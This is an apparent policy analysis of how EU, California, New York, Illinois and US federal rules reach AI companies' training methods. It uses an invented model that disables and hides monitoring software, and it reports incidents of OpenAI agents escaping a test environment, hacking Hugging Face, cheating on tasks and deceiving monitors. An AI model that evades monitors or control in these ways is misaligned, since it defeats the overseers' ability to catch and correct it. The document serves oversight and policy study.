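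According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in a further round of questions how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Training can make a model's reasoning easier or harder to follow, so a full answer would probably have to include some information about how the companies train their models. However, the question doesn't require them to hand over a method, and they could answer mostly with test results.

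As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might do so in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings would raise the question of whether the AI Act's exemption for research activities covers the two incidents, which both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some legal experts doubt that the Act applies to them. If those experts are right, the AI Office may have little power to ask about a training method that a company has used only in the laboratory. The Code is broader, since its signatories are expected to assess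 risks during development as well, but it isn't binding law.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the AI Office's powers to demand information. The European Commission's consolidated texts of Articles 91 and 92 show no amendments, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that nothing already in force was rolled back. The amendments did expand the Office's supervisory role. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and some high-risk uses. The Office can therefore examine both a company's chatbot and the Model Report for the model inside it, which might help it connect a fault in the product with a decision in training.

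Making that connection takes expertise. In July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but warned that there were too few of them and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. An office with those gaps could easily miss the difference between the invented company's two descriptions. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding rules still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations.

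### Confidentiality

Article 78 restricts what the AI Office can do with information about a new method. The text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. An unpublished training method would usually qualify for this protection. The Code confirms that the same protection applies to whatever signatories send under the Safety and Security chapter.

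The article also makes it difficult for the Office to build a library of training methods. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. An official studying how reinforcement learning had changed over five years might find that the Office had deleted its copies of old files that the providers still had.

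The Commission may share information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have signed agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Britain's AI Security Institute may not count as a regulator, since it has no regulation to enforce, though it would be an obvious partner for technical work. Information may also be passed on in warnings, because Article 78 preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue them.

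A warning is probably the most promising of these for people outside the companies. Suppose three companies independently start to reward models for predicting the results of their own actions, and all three Model Reports mention that the models have begun to avoid difficult tasks. Only the AI Office can see the pattern. It couldn't give one company's reward formula to another, but it could perhaps warn that models trained this way may avoid difficult tasks, as long as the warning didn't reveal anything that a single company had kept secret. The Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks, which would include such a warning. A more precise description of the training would make the warning more useful to researchers but harder to reconcile with Article 78.

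### What the scientific panel may see

Articles 90 to 92 do not give members of the Scientific Panel a standing right to read technical files or Model Reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

Panel members have three possible routes to more information. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission may then investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, as long as it gives good reasons and needs the information for its own tasks. Finally, the Commission can appoint individual members to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission decides in each case, and the panel would struggle to justify asking about a new training method unless it already suspected something about it.

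A member who gained access would be involved in applying the Act, so Article 78 would cover her too. It would bar her from publishing λ or describing the reward to her students, but what she learned could still influence which experiment she ran next.

### Requests from the public

Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for documents, including those it has received from companies, under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. This right could therefore cover a Model Report that the AI Office holds, but not a technical file that the provider has never handed over. Whether it covers reports that officials have only viewed through a secure link could be disputed, since the Code requires signatories to provide access but doesn't specifically require a copy.

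The Commission must refuse a request for a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only some passages are sensitive, it should release the rest. An alignment researcher could argue that the public has a strong interest in knowing how companies train models that have broken into other organisations' computers. The Commission might accept that argument for the results of safety tests but still redact the training method, where the company's commercial interest is most obvious. The researcher could then ask the Commission to reconsider and, if it refused again, go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

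## California's SB 53: risk reports without training methods

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires companies to publish documents about their most capable models, so researchers don't have to request them from an official. The law requires developers to report on catastrophic risk, but not to explain how they trained a model.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. A training method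 that makes a model avoid difficult tasks is therefore outside the law's scope unless it also makes such an incident more likely.

### The transparency report

A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report has seven basic items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The invented company that rewards its model for predicting the results of its own actions could write:

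> The model was released on 1 March 2027. It works in English and Spanish, produces text and code, and is intended for software development. Customers may not use it to develop weapons.

Adding a web address and a contact form would make that a complete report for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their frontier AI framework. If the results showed that a new model hid its actions in tests and the previous one didn't, readers might suspect that the training had changed, though they couldn't tell how.

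A training method is most likely to appear in the summary of other steps. If the company's framework promised a safety review of every new training stage, the company would have to summarise how it had kept that promise for this model. But it could do so without describing any training method, by writing that it had completed all the reviews its framework requires.

A company can include all of this in a longer document, such as the system card that many developers publish with a new model. The law encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice, so any account of training methods in a system card is voluntary. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

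### The frontier AI framework

Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects:

| Subject | Could a new training method appear? |
|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Unlikely |
| Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Only if a change in training triggers new tests |
| Applying safeguards | Yes, if the training is itself a safeguard |
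| Reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Unlikely |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Unlikely |
| Updating the framework and deciding when a model is substantially modified | Yes, as a general criterion |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | No |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Unlikely |
| Internal governance | No |
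| Managing risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Yes, if the method affects oversight |

The framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, so it describes procedures and need not mention how the company trained any one of them. The company might write that it counts any model with a new stage of reinforcement learning as substantially modified. A reader who later saw a transparency report for an updated model could then guess that the model had gone through such a stage. However, the company could instead use a criterion based on test scores, which would reveal nothing about training.

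The subject of internal use is more likely to lead a company to disclose its training methods. Suppose the company's staff monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and a new training method makes that reasoning unreadable. The company would need another way to catch the model if it got around the company's controls. If adding one materially changed the framework, the company would have to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. An honest company would probably mention there that the reasoning had become harder to read, and it might mention that the new training method was the cause.

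Companies must comply with their own frameworks, so a company would have a legal duty to describe every new training method only if it had promised to. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be.

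### Confidential summaries of internal use

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they give the Office another reasonable schedule in writing.

These summaries could alert the state to the effects of a new method while it is still in the laboratory. Imagine that the invented company's model has started switching off monitoring software. The software sometimes interrupts the model's work, which spoils its predictions and lowers its reward. The company might report:

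> The model occasionally disables monitoring tools during long software tasks. We have added a second monitor that it cannot access, and we assess the catastrophic risk as low.

The Office would learn about the behaviour and the safeguard but not the reward that caused the behaviour. The law requires a summary of the risk assessment, and a company can assess a risk without explaining its cause.

The Office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. SB 53 allows the Office to send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

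### Incident reports

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
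- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The invented company's incident might meet the last definition if the model hid what it had done to the monitoring software. The company would have to report the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, along with a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It would not have to include the root-cause analysis that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send to the AI Office, so it could again leave out the reward.

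Incident reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act. From January 2027, the Office must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. A researcher might learn that three models had deceived their developers that year, but not which models they were or whether their training had anything in common.

### False statements and penalties

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

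A company doesn't make a false statement merely by leaving a training method out of its reports. But it would probably mislead the public if it said its staff could rely on a model's written reasoning to detect sabotage, while knowing that a new training method had made that reasoning unreliable. The company could correct this by withdrawing the claim, without describing the method.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, whereas the EU can fine a company of that size up to 3 per cent. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that published no transparency report would not face a fine under it.

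The state also has no routine way to check what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Who may blow the whistle, and to whom

SB 53's own whistleblower protection applies to a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would usually qualify, but an engineer who designed a dangerous reward might not, even though the engineer might know far more about it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

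A covered employee may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency rules. The company may not punish her for the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it.

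The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. If she sent the reward formula to an alignment researcher at a university, SB 53 would not protect her, even if that researcher was the person most likely to understand the danger. She could give the formula to the Attorney General if it helped show the danger, but her report would be exempt from the Public Records Act.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on any investigation and share the concerns at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any the employee accuses. Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations. Since SB 53 doesn't prohibit any training method or require its disclosure, an engineer with only that protection who thinks a method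 is unsafe might have no violation to report.

### Why lawmakers asked about risk

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose a policy. Much of the new law's emphasis on risk comes from their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

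The report draws lessons from the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The report therefore recommends transparency about AI companies' internal risk assessments and research findings, with access for policymakers and external experts.

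The comparison with tobacco works less well for training methods. Scientists could link smoking to lung cancer by studying smokers, without knowing how companies made cigarettes. An AI developer may not have discovered its model's most dangerous tendency, and then even an honest risk report would omit it. An outside researcher who knew the training method might think to look for that tendency.

Lawmakers had some idea of how training could cause danger. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) illustrated loss of control with an early experiment by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. A system trained to score points in a boat-racing game found that it could score more by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by winning the race. The committee presented the bill as a way to learn how developers assess and limit such risks,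 but the bill didn't require developers to disclose what they reward in training.

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 without revealing whether it used reinforcement learning. The committee wrote that the bill would provide some insight into the whole process from initial training onwards, which overstates what developers must disclose about training.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted the bill to require less disclosure. They argued that it should exempt any information containing trade secrets instead of making developers justify redacting it. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it relied on disclosure rather than prescriptive technical mandates. It also said the requirements would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. A law based on what companies already published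 was unlikely to make them disclose training methods they kept secret.

The industry groups didn't need to remove a duty to disclose training methods, because the bill had none in July 2025, when the same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set out its contents. But the July version would have given outsiders more to work with:

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
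| Risk assessments from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Published safety document | "Specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the risk assessments | The developer's approach to ten subjects, with no mention of reproducibility |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
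| Independent audits | Annual from 2030, under the committee's amendments | None |
| Loss of control that developers must report | Causing death, injury or financial or property damage | Causing death or injury |

Publishing the internal-use assessments would have made the biggest difference to alignment researchers. They could have learned that the invented company's unreleased model was disabling monitoring software, then tested whether similar training had the same effect on an open model. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

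### The law's first year

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. This is plausible under the law's definitions, since the known harm did not include death or injury and seems to have been far below $1 billion. The July 2025 wording on financial and property damage might have covered it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

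OpenAI then asked California to expand the law's safeguards, although it had originally opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Judging by Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the law had still not changed by mid-November. Two other new laws concern auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register starting in 2029.

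Attorney General Rob Bonta meanwhile used another way to get information, an investigative subpoena. His office served it on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

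The lawsuit could reveal more about training than SB 53 does. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over relevant documents, his lawyers could ask what OpenAI rewarded these models for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that lawsuits took decades to bring the tobacco companies' evidence to light. A court could also keep OpenAI's training methods secret. OpenAI told Boone that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

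California may still demand more from developers. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, broader incident reporting, emergency shutdown mechanisms and auditors inside AI companies. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and Moses, writing that day, was still waiting for them to be published. An auditor inside a company could watch it develop a new training method, but California has not yet written the rules that would determine whether the auditor could tell anyone about it.

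## New York's RAISE Act and the audits required by Illinois

New York's legislature passed its frontier model law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. This first version was stricter than California's law in several ways. Governor Hochul approved it on 19 December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original text with a version of California's law.

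### The version that New York repealed

Under the 2025 text, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model or using it internally for anything other than training and testing. The protocol had to explain how the company would reduce the risk of critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that killed 100 people, and how it would test for that risk. The public would get a redacted copy. The attorney general could ask for a copy redacted only where federal law required it, so a company couldn't withhold a passage from the attorney general merely because it contained a trade secret.

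A training method would have appeared in the protocol only if the company counted it as a protection. The hypothetical company might have presented its prediction reward as a way to prevent side effects. If it had used the reward only to make the model a better programmer, it could have left the reward out of the protocol.

The 2025 text also made developers keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Replicating a test is much easier than replicating training. The invented company's record might read:

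> We gave the model 200 long software tasks on a simulated server with monitoring software installed. We counted a run as a failure if the model stopped the monitor before finishing the task. The model failed 14 runs.

With the tasks and the server's settings attached, an outsider who had access to the model could repeat the test and check whether she also got a failure rate of about 7 per cent, but she would learn nothing about the reward or the stages of training.

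The record could still have helped her indirectly. She could have trained several small open models with different rewards and given each the company's test. If only the models rewarded for accurate predictions stopped the monitor, she would have had evidence that this reward can cause the behaviour, though no proof that the company had used it.

But the 2025 text gave her no right to read the record. Developers only had to keep it while they deployed the model and for five years afterward. Even the attorney general had a right to see only the protocol, not the test records, and might have needed a subpoena to get those.

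One training method, knowledge distillation, did affect which models the 2025 text covered. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model using a larger one or its outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model was covered if the computation for it cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Anyone who learned that the text covered such a small model could have inferred that its developer had used distillation. The final law has no such rule for distilled models.

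| | 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure | No such duty |
| State access to the main safety document | Almost unredacted, on request | No specific right to an unredacted copy |
| Internal use | Protocol needed before most internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Model acts without a user's request | Reportable if it clearly shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes certain kinds of harm, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
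| Misleading omissions | Banned if the developer makes them knowingly | No separate ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The ban on omissions might have had some effect on training methods. Suppose the invented company's protocol described its monitoring software but left out that the reward gave the model a reason to switch the software off. The attorney general could have argued that the company knowingly made a materially misleading omission. Under the final law, she would have to show that the company's statements about the monitor were themselves misleading.

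Hochul said the final law would create a "unified benchmark" with California, Government Technology reported. The law removed the attorney general's almost unredacted access, which was probably the greatest loss for someone seeking information about training methods. The most useful addition for that purpose was a specialised office with the power to make rules.

### What the final law adds to California's

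Most of the duties in the final text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as S8828, are the same as California's, but a few go further.

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects listed in California's law. In California, a company might write only that it trains its models to refuse requests for help with weapons. New York could reasonably expect it to explain whether it does this with example conversations or reinforcement learning, and how it checks the result. Since most companies will probably publish one framework for the whole country, readers elsewhere would benefit too. But training itself isn't one of the ten subjects, so the stricter wording doesn't cover methods used only to make models more capable.

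Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The earlier report may include less about the cause, because engineers can take weeks to trace a model's behaviour back to the reward used in training. A developer that finds the cause later can amend its report but doesn't have to.

The office must also agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries of internal-use risk assessments, whereas in California the developer can choose a reasonable schedule itself.

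Both the summaries and the incident reports are supposed to be exempt from New York's freedom of information law. But the exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A researcher could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt, though a court would probably treat the reference as a drafting mistake.

Large developers must register with the office and pay a share of its costs. The registration statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when material information in it changes.

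### Could the office ask for training methods?

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the law and says it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. Examples include information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. The list is open-ended, and Davis Wright Tremaine describe the rulemaking power as broad.

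The first example offers the easiest route to a training method. If the invented company's model hid the fact that it had switched off its monitor, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to report the incident. The office could adopt a rule like this:

Within 60 days of reporting a critical safety incident, the developer must send the office an analysis of the incident's causes, including any feature of the model's training that contributed.

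The company would then have to disclose the prediction reward, and perhaps λ, the weight it gave to accurate predictions. This disclosure would resemble the root-cause analysis in the EU's Code of Practice. It would not cover methods that hadn't yet contributed to an incident.

A rule requiring developers to describe every new training method before release would be much harder to defend. To defend it, the office could point out that the legislature found mandatory, standardised disclosures necessary, and cite *AuditBench* as evidence that the training method affects how well audits work.

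A company could reply that the examples all concern incidents, plans and safety documents, and that the law's purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. It could also point out that the legislature had just repealed a duty to keep replicable test records, and that even the repealed text didn't require developers to describe their training. A court might well conclude that such a large new duty should come from the legislature. A weaker argument is that the office may only "consider" new requirements, since considering them would be pointless if the office could never adopt any.

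A narrower rule might survive. The office could require a company to describe a new method only when it materially affects the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, for example by making the model's written reasoning unreadable to the staff who monitor it. The company would still be the first to decide whether the effect was material.

The office would also have to decide who could read the descriptions. The exemptions from the freedom of information law are for incident reports and internal-use assessments, so they wouldn't automatically cover a new kind of report. Companies would ask for trade-secret protection, and the office would probably grant it.

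The registration form is another possible route, because it must contain "all the information required by the office". If the office required a list of training stages, adding a stage could count as a material change and oblige the company to file again. But the law itself lists only items about the company's identity, ownership and contacts for the form, so a question about reinforcement learning would seem out of place.

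### DIGIT prepares for January

The office is now called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that DIGIT's first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he oversees the introduction of the RAISE Act. To judge whether a description of a training method is complete, DIGIT will also need staff who have trained models.

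DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT appears to have published no draft rules by early December, so at first companies will probably have only the duties in the law itself.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November. It will also investigate potential harms from AI and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Besides the RAISE Act, the unit's responsibilities include digital scams, privacy threats and, from June 2027, new protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

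Spangler mentions that James's office also has a whistleblower portal for technology workers. An engineer could use it to report a dangerous reward, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections like those in California's law, so she would have to rely on other laws if her employer punished her.

On the day the registration portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). More than 80 researchers from across the state will test advanced AI systems there, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The RAISE Act gives them no right to see developers' documents, but it lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which might include a centre at a public university. If so, the researchers could learn that a company's unreleased model disables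 monitoring software and design a test for it, but they would still have to guess what behaviour the company had rewarded in training.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stricter bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years would report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated. Spending would bring in well-funded companies that haven't yet released a product.
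- They would report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours.
- Independent examiners with a state licence would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.
- DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

The quarterly reports would show how much of a company's research is done by AI systems, but not necessarily what those systems discover. A company could report that AI now runs 80 per cent of its training experiments without describing any new methods.

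The bill is only a proposal, but its examiners might see more. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners should have the same technical background as the companies' own researchers. He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. An examiner with more time could ask how the company had trained the models involved.

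### Sharing reports among states

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the agents that hacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released.

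New York is well placed to start such an exchange. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, and the law lets it send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governments. It may take trade secrets into account when it does so.

The other two states would find it harder to share information in return. California's Office of Emergency Services can share incident reports but has no similar permission for the summaries. Illinois can send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which probably means Illinois agencies. Most of the shared information might therefore come from New York.

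Companies would also have reason to worry that shared reports could become public. New York's law exempts the reports the state shares from its freedom of information law, but a copy held by another state could fall under that state's rules. For Narayan's proposal to work, recipients would need similar exemptions or an agreement on who controls the copies.

An exchange would let more officials read the reports but wouldn't add to their content. A specialist in another state might recognise that two companies' models had developed the same habit of switching off monitors, but she couldn't tell whether the companies had used the same reward unless they had volunteered that information.

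### What the Illinois auditors will examine

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. The Illinois law's other duties largely follow California's, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is the same as New York's.

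The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

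The Illinois law requires a third-party auditor to check whether a company has complied with the part of the law that covers its framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements. DLA Piper (2026) describes this less precisely as an audit of AI models. The required audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protections, which are in other parts of the law. A company with a dangerous model could pass if it had written accurate documents and kept its promises.

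The Illinois General Assembly's text gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work. Training records aren't on a list of guaranteed documents, so access to them depends on what the auditor has to check. Since companies must comply with their own frameworks, much depends on what they promised there:

| What the invented company's framework says | What the auditor would check | Would she learn about the prediction reward? |
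|---|---|---|
| "We review the safety of every new training stage." | Whether the company reviewed each new stage | Almost certainly |
| "We treat a model as substantially modified if its score on our cyberattack test rises by more than 10 per cent." | The scores before and after each update | Probably not |
| "We monitor our models by reading their written reasoning." | Whether the company does this and its claims about it are accurate | Possibly, if training has made the reasoning harder to read |

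To check the first promise, the auditor would need a list of the year's new training stages and the company's review of each. A serious review would explain the reward and might give λ. To check the second, she would need only a spreadsheet of test results. The audit therefore gives companies another reason to avoid detailed promises about training.

She is also entitled to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, so she could read any description of the reward that the company had blacked out in its transparency report. She would need another reason to ask about the reward if the report had never described it.

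A company could argue that its training code wasn't reasonably necessary for a compliance audit. The law doesn't specify who would resolve such a dispute. The auditor's strongest response would probably be to record in her report what she couldn't check.

### The published audit report

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed". The company must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions where necessary to protect trade secrets or security.

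Suppose the invented company had promised to review every new training stage but forgot to review the one that introduced the prediction reward. The public might read:

> We examined the company's records of training changes for four model releases. In one case, the company added [redacted] to the reward without completing the safety review that its framework requires. It completed the review seven weeks later.

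An alignment researcher would learn that the company had changed its reward and could look for changes in that model's behaviour. She would have learned less under California's law. If the company had completed the review on time, she might have read in the report only that it had substantially complied. Researchers could therefore learn more about a company's training when it breaks its promises.

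Illinois officials might not see the redacted passages either. The company must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. They can request access to the report, but the law lets the company redact that version too. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The repealed New York text gave that state's attorney general a much clearer right to read material withheld from the public.

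Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may take a while to appear. A company that is never audited can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A company might eventually be able to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois law. Illinois must first have designated the federal document as equivalent, and the document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

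## National reporting rules in the United States and China

For just under fifteen months, the United States had a national reporting duty that could have covered a new training method before a company used it. President Biden created the duty on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies for national defence.

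### The federal duty that ended in January 2025

The order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the three states later chose. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to keep the federal government informed about:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from attack;
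- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

On a broad reading, the first item covered training methods. But a company could have argued that it only had to say when it would train a model and how large the training run would be.

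In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to require these reports. That September the department proposed a rule under which companies would tell its Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter if they had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

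The first notice would have revealed little more than that a training run existed. The Bureau's questions could have gone much further, covering the order's three subjects and anything else that bore on national security or a model's safety or reliability. An official could have asked the invented company what it planned to reward, and perhaps even the value of λ, months before the model existed. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office must show that it needs such a number to assess compliance.

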